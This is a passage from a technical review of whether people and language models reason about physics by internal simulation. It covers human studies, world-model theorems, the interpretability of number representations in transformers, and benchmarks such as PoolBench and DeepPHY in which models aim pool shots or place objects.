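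Battaglia and colleagues also tested an account without simulation, in which people judge from learned combinations of features such as a tower's height. It did worse than the simulation account in every experiment. They estimated from the variability of the answers that each judgment drew on about three to seven simulations. These experiments are good tests of whether predictions change correctly with the scene, but they don't test how people choose actions, because the participants only judged what would happen.

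Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum studied choice directly in *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (2019). In their computer game, a player picks one of three tools and places it somewhere in a two-dimensional scene to get a red object into a green area. The player acts once per attempt, then watches the result. On average, people solved 81% of the levels and needed about 4.5 attempts.

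The "Sample, Simulate, Update" model applies the selection rule to a handful of candidates. It proposes placing a tool above or below a movable object and runs that placement four times through a noisy physics engine. The score depends on how much closer the red object comes to the goal than it would without a tool. If the score is high enough, the model acts, and if several proposals fall short, it tries the best one so far. It learns which placements to propose next from both simulated and real outcomes. Across levels, the number of attempts it needed correlated with the human number at 0.71, and its success rate with the human rate at 0.86. Removing the sampling rule, the simulation or the updating worsened the fit to human performance.

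Allen and colleagues also tested a direct mapping on the same game. They trained a neural network on 4,500 random levels and let it keep learning during the test, but it solved levels at a rate barely above chance. This is weak evidence about language models, which are far larger and are trained on a great deal of text about physics. The simulation model could only work forwards, which was a problem in one level where the sensible first step was to get a ball over a barrier. People can discover that step by reasoning backwards from the goal, but the model solved the level only 8% of the time.

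One objection from Davis and Marcus is that people often succeed where simulation would be impractical. Someone who shakes a closed box full of objects can tell from a simple rule about closed containers that the objects are still inside, without computing every collision. Simulation also needs a complete starting state, while people reason well about half-hidden objects or a table they haven't bought yet. And it is best suited to prediction, whereas people also have to plan and design.

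The second objection is that people make mistakes that a good engine wouldn't. They misjudge balance beams, although the same mechanics governs towers of blocks. In the pendulum experiments, people placed a bucket fairly accurately to catch the falling bob, but sketched its path badly. Davis and Marcus conclude that simulation is at most a small part of human physical reasoning. They add that the theory makes no general predictions until someone specifies which problems people use the engine to solve.

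Smith and colleagues reply that the studies with large errors tend to use abstract diagrams or ask people to explain principles. They suggest that such tasks engage a separate, more rule-based system, and that the physics engine handles realistic scenes. This explanation fits the pendulum results, but it requires people to have more than one method. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2023) partly address the problem of incomplete information in *Grounded physical language understanding with probabilistic programs and simulated worlds*. They gave people 64 verbal descriptions of blocks on a table, many of which left positions or heights open. Their program generated scenes that fitted each description and ran them through a physics engine. The program's average ratings accounted for about 76% of the variation in people's ratings, and matched them better than the ratings of a language model that answered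 directly.

Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020) found a more specific problem, which they called a conjunction fallacy. People sometimes rated two physical events together as more likely than one of them alone. Counting the results of simulations can't produce this error, because each event happens in every run where both do. Bass and colleagues (2021) replied that people simulate only the objects a question makes relevant. Asking about both events and asking about one then lead to different partial simulations, whose counts can differ. Their model fitted human answers well on scenes like those in the 2020 study, and it illustrates how the incomplete simulations described above can still predict particular errors.

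It is still possible that people reason about physics with general rules instead of a simulator. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* reports evidence that people have a mental resource specifically for physical reasoning, but allows that it could consist of such rules. Studies of people offer useful experimental designs for testing language models, but little evidence for or against simulation in them, because a network trained on text may have learned a different method.

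### Whether a competent agent must contain a world model

A different argument skips the experiments and tries to prove that anything good enough at acting must have a model of its surroundings. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces the idea to the good regulator theorem of 1970, which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider that theorem weak. In their reading, it establishes only that the regulator follows a fixed policy, which could be to take the same action in every state. They proved a stronger result, from these premises:

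- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, the rules never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the whole state and always responds in the same way to the same history and goal.
- Goals can consist of a sequence of up to n sub-goals, with n greater than 1, or a choice between such sequences.
- For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

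By a world model, they mean an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Under the premises, anyone who can query the agent can recover such an estimate, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with a probability of 0.8 and an agent that does at least 90% as well as possible, the error is at most 0.06 if n is 101. If n is 2, the limit is about 0.6, so the estimate gives almost no information about the probability.

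In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. For example, a player about to attempt the same shot 100 times might first have to commit to potting the ball either at most k times or more than k times. A competent player whose success rate is 80% will pick "more" when k is 50 and "at most" when k is 95. The choice flips when k is close to 80, so an observer can estimate the success rate from where it flips. Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

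None of this covers a single pool shot. If the shot is one action and the goal is to pot a ball immediately, then n is 1 and the formula gives no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues proved separately that an agent can be optimal for every goal that its next action must achieve immediately, even though no method could infer anything about the transition probabilities from its choices. Choosing the better of two shots requires only ranking them correctly, and the ranking is the same whether their success rates are 90% and 50% or 20% and 10%.

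The other premises don't fit pool well either. Positions and angles are continuous, and a player can't get from every state to every other because potted balls stay down. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of the state, which is closer to a language model that samples its tokens. The result still requires finitely many states and goals with several steps.

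For continuous states, the guarantee in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) requires infinitely many goals. In practice, four goals were enough to recover an accurate model from an agent controlling a simulated two-joint arm, and better agents tended to contain better models. But the arm makes many small movements to reach the target, unlike a player who strikes once. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that agents generally can't be competent at every goal in a large world. It shows that competence at a limited set of goals guarantees knowledge of only some transitions.

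A whole frame of pool is closer to the kind of task the theorem covers, because a player has to leave the cue ball in a good place for the next shot. Even there, a recovered model could describe only how each shot changes the balls' resting positions, not how they roll in between. Richens and colleagues also state that the theorem shows that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem applies to any design, including an enormous lookup table that lists a good action for every history and goal. Someone could recover the transition probabilities by querying the table, although looking up an entry involves no simulation.

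## What a transformer would need to run one

Suppose a language model receives the pool table from the earlier example and immediately gives the aim angle. To find the angle by internal simulation, the network has to turn the digits of the coordinates into quantities it can calculate with, propose one or more angles, and compute where each would send the balls. It then has to compare the outcomes and convert the best angle into digits. Most of this has to happen in the forward pass that produces the first digit. Researchers have studied some of these steps separately, mainly how models represent and add numbers.

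### How models represent numbers

A network could represent a number by how far the hidden state lies along a single direction. To tell the whole numbers from 0 to 999 apart, it would have to resolve a thousandth of the range. Periodic codes make this easier. A code with period 10 places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, so 3, 13 and 23 share a position. Neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so a small disturbance doesn't turn one into another. The circle gives only the last digit, so the network would still need a code with a longer period, or the position along the single direction, to represent the number's size.

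Language models represent numbers using both a straight line and circles. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted the hidden states for the numbers 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B with one straight component and four circles, of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, a shape they call a helix. To test whether the models use the helix to add, they replaced the hidden state of the first number in a sum with the fitted helix for a different number and measured how much the score of the new answer rose. In GPT-J it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the other number's full hidden state and 3.09 when they used a smooth curve with the same number of terms. The helix recovered less of the full hidden state's effect when the task was to multiply by 1.5 (5.16 against 7.86), so models may use additional codes for that task.

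*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports similar wave-like codes in six models for numbers in ordinary sentences. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) argues that earlier probes underestimated how precise these codes are.

A periodic pattern in a network doesn't show that the network can use it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same data. The LSTM had the stronger period-10 signal, but a probe did no better than chance at reading the last digit from it, because other differences between the numbers obscured the signal and made numbers with different last digits overlap. For the transformer,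 the probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

Much of this evidence concerns whole numbers that fit into a single token. A coordinate such as 0.9542 arrives as several tokens, which the network must combine, weighting each by its place. The intervention by Baeumel and colleagues changed only the last digit of a sum, which suggests that models handle hundreds, tens and units partly separately. That suits written arithmetic, but a simulation also has to compare distances, which depend on the whole value.

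### Updating a position

The simplest update in a simulation is

new position = position + speed × time step

so the network has to multiply and add. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that models add by rotating the circles of the helix, as on a clock. For 23 + 58, the period-10 dial starts at 3 and moves on by 8 places to 1, while the period-100 dial ends at 81. GPT-J has 28 layers. Attention steps, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last position, feed-forward steps in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the output. GPT-J got 80.5% of these sums right and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

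Longer numbers add a difficulty, because the model writes the leading digit first and has to know what the columns to its right will carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit per token. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds add up to 5. The columns to the right add up to 14 and 11, and they contribute

14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounding this down gives a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit is 6. When the model added three ten-digit numbers, its hidden states varied smoothly with this quantity, and its mistakes clustered near whole numbers. The pattern fits an estimate with random noise of about 0.05. At 1.51 the noise would almost never change the carry, but at 1.98 it would push the estimate up to 2 about one time in three. Wen and colleagues also shifted hidden states from one carry value towards the next and found that the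 output digit changed. States near a boundary needed a smaller shift.

Multiplication is less reliable, at least in small models. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five of them 16,991 products to complete without writing out any steps. Qwen3.5-2B answered 56.4% correctly, but only 26.5% when both numbers had three digits. Its errors were small, averaging 1.1% of the correct product, and its wrong tens digits usually had the correct parity (even or odd). A model that tracks a number's approximate size and the parity of its digits could make errors like these.

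An error of 1.1% can still be too large for an action. In the launch example, the angle depends on 9.8 × 8. If that product is 1.1% off, the ball lands nearly 9 cm from the target, outside the 3 cm tolerance.

These figures don't limit what a network can calculate. Studies of written arithmetic show how models produce exact digits, but a network could do its physics in another representation and convert only the result to digits. For example, if it stores position and speed as lengths along two directions and the time step is fixed, the update is a weighted sum, which one layer can compute without carrying any digits.

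### The first digit of the angle

Converting the angle to digits is risky because the model has to write the first digit before the others. Suppose it adds 112.4 and 87.5 to get an angle of 199.9°. The columns to the right of the hundreds add up to 99.9, which is 0.999 of the amount needed to carry a 1. With the noise that Wen and colleagues estimated, the model would carry a 1 by mistake about half the time and begin with a 2. If it then wrote the remaining digits as it had calculated them, the answer would be 299.9°, which is 100° off. If it took the 2 into account, it could still write 200.0° and be only 0.1° off.

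Larger models make this type of mistake too. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Most errors were either wrong carries when a column added up to 9 or 10, or sums in which one number was misaligned by a few places. These accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those by GPT-5. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens hold three digits. Pool coordinates are much shorter, so these error rates don't apply to them.

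For most angles, the first digit needs only a rough result. The model could work out the details in later passes, but each layer's attention step can read earlier positions only as they stood after the layer before it. If the first pass computes a collision by layer 30, the second pass can read the result from layer 31 onwards, but not earlier. Only the written digit goes back to the bottom of the network. So writing 1, 3 and 7 in three passes gives the model more computation, but doesn't let it simulate a shot three times as long.

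### How many updates fit into one pass

Simulating one second of a ball's flight in steps of 0.01 s takes 100 updates, each of which depends on the one before. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, so even if every layer completed one update, they would cover only the first 0.4 seconds of the flight.

It also needs some layers to read the coordinates and produce the answer. If ten layers do that, thirty remain, and the steps have to be at least 1/30 s long. The simplest stepping rule moves the ball at its current speed and then adjusts the speed for gravity. Its error in the final height is

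½ × g × flight time × time step

which is about 5 cm for steps of 0.01 s and 16 cm for steps of 1/30 s. One layer per update is also generous. GPT-J used layers 9 to 18 to build a single two-digit sum, and at that rate 40 layers would have room for four.

The network can also simulate a flight without taking small steps. Under constant gravity, a ball launched with upward speed v changes height by exactly vt − ½gt² in time t, so the network can move it from launch to landing in one jump. The same is true of any linear system, in which each new state is a fixed matrix times the old one. Instead of multiplying by the matrix a hundred times to take a hundred steps, the network can multiply once by the matrix's hundredth power. Training can store that power in the weights if the matrix is always the same, but if the matrix depends on values in the prompt, such as a spring's stiffness or the length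 of the time step, the network has to compute it.

Pool needs more than one jump because collisions interrupt the motion, so the network would have to go from event to event, as Kantor's simulator does. A simple pot has two events, the collision and the ball's arrival at the pocket. If each event takes five layers, thirty layers would cover six events, which is enough for many ordinary shots but not for Kantor's 61-event stroke. More balls on the table add little depth, because the network can check the possible collisions in parallel.

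The five layers per event are only an assumption, but the estimate still shows that a model of this size can't simulate a long flight in steps of a hundredth of a second before it writes its first token. It could fit a short simulation with a few large steps.

### Comparing candidate shots

The network can simulate shots at several candidate angles in parallel, in different parts of the hidden state or at different token positions. This takes width instead of depth, since each candidate needs its own representation of the moving balls.

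Covering the full circle in steps of 0.1° would take 3,600 candidates, far too many for a hidden state of a few thousand numbers. The network could instead test ten angles, pick the best, and test ten more in a range a tenth as wide. Four rounds would reduce the spacing from 36° to 0.036°. But each round depends on the result of the one before, so with two events per shot and five layers per event, the four rounds would use all 40 layers. The early rounds might not help, because their candidates could all miss, and the network would then need a score that still improves as the aim gets closer to the right one.

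The network would need less computation if it started from the ghost-ball angle of −2.06° and simulated only that shot. If the simulation predicted 3° of throw, the network could correct the aim by about 0.14°. This would still be internal simulation, although the ghost-ball formula would have determined most of the final angle.

With several candidates, the network also has to select one. An attention step can give most of its weight to the candidate with the highest score, but if two candidates score almost equally, it will blend them, and the shot will probably miss.

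### What a chain of thought adds

Once a model has written a ball's position in its chain of thought, it can use all 40 layers again for the next part of the shot. A model could work through all 100 updates of the flight this way, although it would have to round each position to the digits it writes.

Written text can extend a simulation only if it contains the intermediate results. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, cites experiments in which meaningless filler tokens preserved much of the benefit of a chain of thought on some tasks. Filler is the same whatever the network has calculated, so it can't carry a ball's position from one pass to the next. It could help only with work that runs in parallel, such as checking more candidates. Wang distinguishes between the written text, the hidden states and the amount of computation, and argues that most of the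 reasoning usually happens in the hidden states. The paper allows for exceptions when a task forces the model to write down its intermediate steps. Simulating a shot that needs more updates than the network has layers would be such a task.

If the model had simulated the shot before it started writing, a probe might find the answer in the early hidden states. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for final answers this way on twelve tasks, none of which involved physical actions. They used Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the tasks. One task was to determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The models counted through the list in their chains of thought, and the probe predicted the answer along the way. For Qwen3-32B, the probe's accuracy was 51% after the second-to-last digit,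 no better than guessing, and 94% after the last. For the smaller model, it rose from 51% to 97% at the same point.

In another task, the model had to determine whether a path connects two points in a network of arrows. A probe could read the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop. Xu and colleagues also tried to predict the tokens the model was about to write. In the smaller model, the probe's top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy declined for tokens further ahead.

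For general knowledge questions, the early hidden states contained hints of the answer, but the probe's best early guesses were less accurate than the answers the model gave without a chain of thought. A model that reasons about a pool shot might similarly start with a rough idea of the direction and get the exact angle only near the end. The comparison is loose, because Xu and colleagues chose tasks whose answers come from a small fixed set of tokens, and a probe can also miss information that is there.

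### Transformers trained on springs

Small transformers trained only on motion can show whether this type of network can learn a physical update at all. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained 25 transformers to predict the next position and speed of a mass on a spring. They generated 5,000 sequences of 65 positions and speeds, with different springs and time steps. The networks had one to five layers and hidden states of only 2 to 32 numbers.

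The equation for the spring can be written as a matrix A that turns the current position and speed into their rates of change. Kantamneni and colleagues considered three numerical methods that a network might use to get from one state to the next over a time step Δt:

- The linear multistep method combines several past states and their rates of change. It needs the matrix AΔt.
- The Taylor expansion starts from the latest state and adds corrections that use higher and higher powers of AΔt.
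- The matrix exponential combines all of those corrections into a single matrix, e^(AΔt), which gives the next state exactly.

Without friction, the matrix exponential gives the new position as

x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt)

where x is the position, v the speed, and ω measures how fast the spring oscillates. If ω is 1 and someone releases the mass at x = 1, it will be at −0.99 three seconds later. A Taylor expansion that stops at the third power puts it at −3.5. The time steps in the training data could be as long as a full oscillation, so a method that works only for short steps would often have failed.

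Each method requires the network to compute a different intermediate value, so the researchers looked for those values in the hidden states. They had tested their checks on a simpler task, predicting y = wx from earlier pairs of x and y, where the intermediate value is w. Even there, a network can get the right answer without computing w, by multiplying an earlier y by the ratio of the new x to the earlier x. Failing to find an intermediate value therefore rules out only the methods that need it.

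For the spring without friction, the checks gave these results:

| Check | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a probe reads the intermediate value (1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between a better encoding and better predictions | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of the variation in a hidden state that the value explains | 42% | 53% | 78% |
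| Networks that still beat guessing after the intervention | 44% | 44% | 72% |

In the intervention, the researchers replaced a hidden state with one they had rebuilt from the intermediate value alone. The predictions after this replacement were about ten times as accurate with the matrix exponential as with the other methods. The researchers also rebuilt hidden states for a different time step, to see whether the network would predict as if the step had changed. This again worked best with the matrix exponential.

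The other two values may be present only as by-products. When the researchers built artificial hidden states from the matrix exponential alone, probes for the other methods scored about as well on them as on the real ones. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the networks probably use the matrix exponential, possibly along with something else. The evidence was much weaker for springs with friction, where the matrix exponential explained at most 16% of the variation in a hidden state.

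These networks had learned a forward model that predicts the next state directly, which is broadly consistent with the depth estimate. They only continued a motion already under way, so they had no actions to compare.

### Transformers trained on orbits

A network can also predict motion very well without learning the forces behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It received the planets' coordinates as tokens, each with 7,000 possible values, and predicted the positions that followed. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

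Newton's laws also determine the gravitational force on each planet, so a network that was using those laws should have been able to learn the forces from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then trained it on forces in many solar systems and searched for a formula that described its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and one of them was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

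In a broader test, copies of the network were trained on 100 small datasets whose answers depended on the masses, positions and velocities. A network that represented those quantities should have treated similar physical states alike, but this one often didn't.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks learn separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. They found something similar with the board game Othello, where networks that almost always predicted legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly. The incorrect boards tended to allow the same next moves as the real one, so the networks had learned enough about the board to predict the next move but not much more. Similarly, a model that has learned to produce good aim angles may represent only what it needs to choose the angle, which needn't include where the balls end up.

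Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure came partly from how the network received its data. Each of the 7,000 coordinate values had its own token, and at the start of training neighbouring values were as unrelated as distant ones. The network had to learn from examples which values lie close together. It learned this only roughly, so a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud of points. In smaller experiments, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of possible values requires about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map of them. Language models avoid the worst of this problem because they build all numbers from the same ten digits or the same thousand three-digit chunks.

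Liu and colleagues made three changes. They fed coordinates to the network as continuous numbers, which preserves the distances between them. They added noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors. Finally, they let the network see only the current and previous positions, which are enough to work out where a planet goes next under Newton's laws.

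With that limit, a probe could read the gravitational force from the hidden states almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). When the network could see 100 past positions, the R² for force was only about 0.9. The network represented the shape of the orbit instead, and a probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The first network resembles a simulation that computes a force and moves the planet, while the second resembles a formula that fits a curve and continues it. The second made better long-range predictions because a curve fitted through many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone can therefore favour a formula over a simulation.

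The reply only partly closes the gap. Liu and colleagues studied single planets on perfect ellipses with one fixed time step. They also relied on probes, so it is unclear whether the network uses the force to predict the next position.

### From small networks to language models

The spring and orbit experiments show what a transformer can learn when it is trained on only one kind of motion. A general language model is trained on little data of that kind and a great deal of text, including textbooks that explain the formulas. It may have learned to apply those formulas, to write a program, or to associate certain situations with certain answers. It has enough layers to use several methods at once, and the wording of the prompt could affect which one it uses. Song and colleagues found signals that correlate with energy in Qwen3-14B, but only while it was forecasting motion.

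Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general-purpose models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet around its sun, with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt labeled the forces only as "outcomes", so a model first had to infer from ten values that they were gravitational. A model can fail at that and still use gravity correctly when the task is clearly to aim a ball.

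## Tests in which the model chooses the action

The most direct way to test how well a language model acts in a physical scene is to describe the scene, ask for an action and simulate it in a physics engine. Researchers have done this since 2023 with thrown balls, pool shots and puzzles in which the model places an object. Most scores are low, but interpreting them depends on how precise the action had to be, how many attempts the model got and how often a random action would have worked.

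### Bounces and pool shots in 2023

In *SimLM*, Memery and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, PaLM-2 and three sizes of Llama 2, all current in 2023, to choose the starting height and horizontal speed of a ball so that its third bounce lands within 1 m of a point 50 m away. The ball starts with no vertical speed. The models reasoned in writing before they gave the two numbers, and each average covers about 1,000 trials.

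On flat ground, a formula solves this problem. In the collision rule the researchers describe, each bounce multiplies the ball's speed by e, which they set to 0.9. Each hop is therefore slower and shorter than the one before, and the third bounce comes at

distance = v √(2h/g) × (1 + 2e² + 2e⁴)

where v is the horizontal speed and h is the height. From a height of 10 m, the correct speed is 8.9 m/s, and 9 m/s still lands within the allowed metre. Two digits are enough here, so rounding the answer can't explain a large miss.

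The models were not given the value of e. A model that assumed 0.8 and calculated everything else correctly would put the third bounce at 63 m, and one that ignored the loss of energy would put it at 39 m. The average error without examples was 19 m for GPT-3.5-turbo, 35 m for PaLM-2 and 42 m for the smallest Llama 2. Part of that error could come from assuming the wrong value of e.

One worked example should remove this difficulty. At a fixed height, the distance is proportional to the speed for any value of e, so if 7 m/s puts the third bounce at 40 m, 8.75 m/s puts it at 50 m. In some conditions, the prompt included one or two earlier successful throws at other targets. With two such examples, GPT-3.5-turbo still missed by 16 m on average and PaLM-2 by 22 m, so neither was scaling the examples reliably.

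A second version replaced the flat ground with a sine wave. The ball can now hit a slope and bounce backwards, and an accurate answer requires following it from bounce to bounce. Without examples, average errors were between 32 m and 44 m. For comparison, a ball whose third bounce landed back at the starting point would be 50 m off. Examples didn't help, and PaLM-2 got worse with two. Memery and colleagues also showed the models the simulated result of each throw and let them criticise their own answer and try again, up to five times. With this feedback and two examples, PaLM-2's average error fell to 15 m on flat ground and 27 m on the wave.

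The next test used pool. The object ball lay within 10 cm of the table's centre, the prompt gave the positions of the balls and pockets, and the model had to choose all five numbers that describe a stroke. PaLM-2 potted the ball in the named pocket in 1.4% of trials, the other models in 0.5% to 0.7%, and random strokes in 0.4%. In 1,000 trials, that is about fourteen pots for PaLM-2, five to seven for the other models and four by luck, so only PaLM-2's result stands out. The reasoning behind the successful shots was often faulty.

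With simulator feedback and up to three tries, PaLM-2 reached a 2.0% success rate. Three independent tries at 1.4% each would have given about 4%, so the feedback doesn't seem to have improved its choice of actions.

### PoolBench

In *PoolBench*, from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, the model chooses only an angle and a speed, and a deterministic simulator plays the shot. The benchmark has 50 fixed scenarios in seven categories of difficulty. Three frontier models and three small open models each played all 50, for a total of 300 shots. The prompt explained the ghost-ball method of aiming.

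None of the 300 shots potted a ball. If the average success rate had been 1%, the chance of 300 failures would have been about 5%, so the true average was probably below 1%. The evidence about any single model is weaker, because a model that pots 5% of such shots would still fail at all 50 about one time in thirteen.

The benchmark also records legal first contact, which means the cue ball first touches a ball the rules allow the player to hit. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, did best, with legal first contact on 27 of its 50 shots (54%, 95% confidence interval 40.4% to 67.0%). With so few shots, most of the differences between the models are too small to interpret.

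In the earlier worked example, with the balls a metre apart, the cue ball touches the object ball if the aim is within 3.3° of the line between them, but potting it requires an aim within about 0.1° of the correct angle. A player who hit the object ball at a random point would therefore pot it about once in 33 contacts. If all the scenarios were like this one, Claude Sonnet 4's 27 contacts would have produced about one pot by luck, and zero pots wouldn't be surprising.

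The model's angles did depend on the layout. A shot in a random direction would directly hit a ball one metre away less than 2% of the time, and would hit one of seven such balls, none hiding another, only about 13% of the time. The model made legal contact in more than half of its shots, so it must have been using the coordinates in some way. But we can't tell from the number of pots whether it was attempting the ghost-ball calculation and getting it slightly wrong, or just aiming at a ball.

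The 23 shots without legal contact are also ambiguous. Aiming at the middle of a ball requires calculating one arctangent. The model may have miscalculated it, chosen a ball that was blocked or not allowed, or measured the angle from the wrong axis.

For comparison, *PoolBench* includes an oracle, a program that takes the pockets into account. It starts from a geometric solution and searches a small grid of speeds and changes in angle around it. The small changes in angle can correct for throw, so the oracle combines a formula with a little trial and error.

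The benchmark's abstract describes its contribution as the test itself, not the discovery that models fail at it, and proposes three further experiments.

- A rounding ablation would measure how much accuracy the models lose by giving too few digits. One way to do this is to take shots that work, round their angles to a tenth of a degree or a whole degree, and count how many still go in.
- Separating the choice of target from the choice of angle would show which of the two goes wrong. An experimenter could name the ball and the pocket and ask only for the angle, or let the model name them and have a program calculate the angle.
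- Testing reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, would show whether the failure persists when the model has room to calculate.

The third experiment could change the overall findings most, because models that earn full marks on olympiad theory papers can do the ghost-ball calculation in writing. But if they began to pot the easy shots, that calculation would be enough to explain their success.

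### Coarse choices and repeated attempts

Xu, Bu and colleagues (2025) report much higher scores at pool in *DeepPHY*, including one of 100%. They tested 16 models that accept images, the newest from June 2025, in six physical games. In the pool game, the model sees the table from above and has up to 15 shots to pot the 9-ball. On each shot, the cue ball has to hit the lowest-numbered ball first.

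The software aims the cue at the lowest-numbered ball, and the model picks only one of three speeds and one of nine points to strike on the cue ball. It therefore chooses among 27 strokes instead of selecting a continuous action. Xu and colleagues simplified the actions because they considered models unreliable at writing precise coordinates, forces and angles.

The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the models. The last column gives the rates when the model was also asked to predict what its shot would do.

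| Model | First shot | Within 15 shots | Within 15 shots, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.3 | 48 | |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | 0 | 75 | 73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0 | 72.5 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 36.5 | 68 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 0 | 44 | 63 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 0 | 25.7 | 42 |

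Repeated attempts account for much of this. A player with a constant 4.3% chance on each shot would succeed within 15 shots 48% of the time, the same rate as random choice. Half of the 16 models did better than random choice and half did worse.

GPT-4o-mini got its perfect score by playing the same stroke every time, at medium speed with top spin. The balls moved after each shot, and in every trial the 9-ball happened to drop on the eighth shot. Xu and colleagues call the score misleading and attribute it to the model's fixed output and the game's lack of randomness. This suggests that all 100 trials began from the same layout, in which case they were not independent tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36.5% on the first shot may reflect only how often it picked a stroke that worked from that layout.

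The prompt that asked for a prediction is a more direct test of simulation. If a model can predict the outcome of a shot and use the prediction, having to write it down should help. Xu and colleagues conclude that it mostly didn't help and often lowered performance. Their figures are more mixed, since the final pool score rose for 11 of the 16 models. But 11 of the scores with prediction were between 40% and 52%, close to the rate for random choice, and no model potted the 9-ball with its first shot. Perhaps scores rose only because the extra text made the models vary their strokes more.

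The action in *Angry Birds* is closer to continuous. The model gets a screenshot and launches birds at pigs in wooden, stone or ice structures. For each launch, it chooses an angle in whole degrees from 0 to 90 and a power between 0 and 1, and it gets the result before the next launch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cleared 14 of the 34 levels, and Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 cleared 12 each. A non-expert human cleared 22, and random launches cleared 6.

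Luck and extra attempts don't explain the best of these scores, because the random player had the same number of birds. Angles in whole degrees are probably precise enough for many launches. In the earlier launch example, an error of one degree moved the landing point by at most about 22 cm, and a pig or a tower is a large target. A model can therefore do fairly well with a rough approximation of how launch angle and power affect the flight.

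Xu and colleagues report that the models struggled most on levels where a shot had to bring down a structure. Hitting an exposed pig requires only a trajectory, which can be calculated with a formula, whereas a collapse has to be simulated or judged from experience. The observation is consistent with models that can aim but can't predict a collapse. However, Xu and colleagues based it on looking at failures and did not score the two kinds of level separately.

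The models earned about as many stars as the human on the levels they completed. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from January 2025, averaged 2.30 stars on those levels, the human 2.00 and the random player 2.33. Since the random player did as well as the model, the more likely explanation is that weak players complete only the easy levels, where stars are easy to get, and not that a model's "internal simulation" sometimes matches the game, as the paper suggests.

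A third game, PHYRE, is a set of two-dimensional puzzles in which the player adds a ball to a scene to make two objects touch. In *DeepPHY*, the model chooses the ball's position from 25 grid cells and its size from five options. On the first attempt, o3 solved 2.9% of 1,000 puzzles, while random choice solved 1.1%. After ten attempts, o3 had solved 23.1% and random choice 7.6%. Ten independent attempts with a 2.9% chance each would solve about 25%, so o3 may have gained nothing from seeing its failures.

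### Placing a ball in Interphyre

Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, rebuilt this kind of puzzle with a continuous action. In their environment, Interphyre, the model places a red ball by giving its position and radius as three real numbers (x, y, r). The scene is 10 by 10 units, and the radius can range from 0.1 to 2. A physics engine then simulates the result. The goal is usually for two named objects to stay in contact for at least three seconds. Each level has thousands of variants with different positions and sizes, and an exhaustive search over a grid of placements has confirmed that every variant has a solution.

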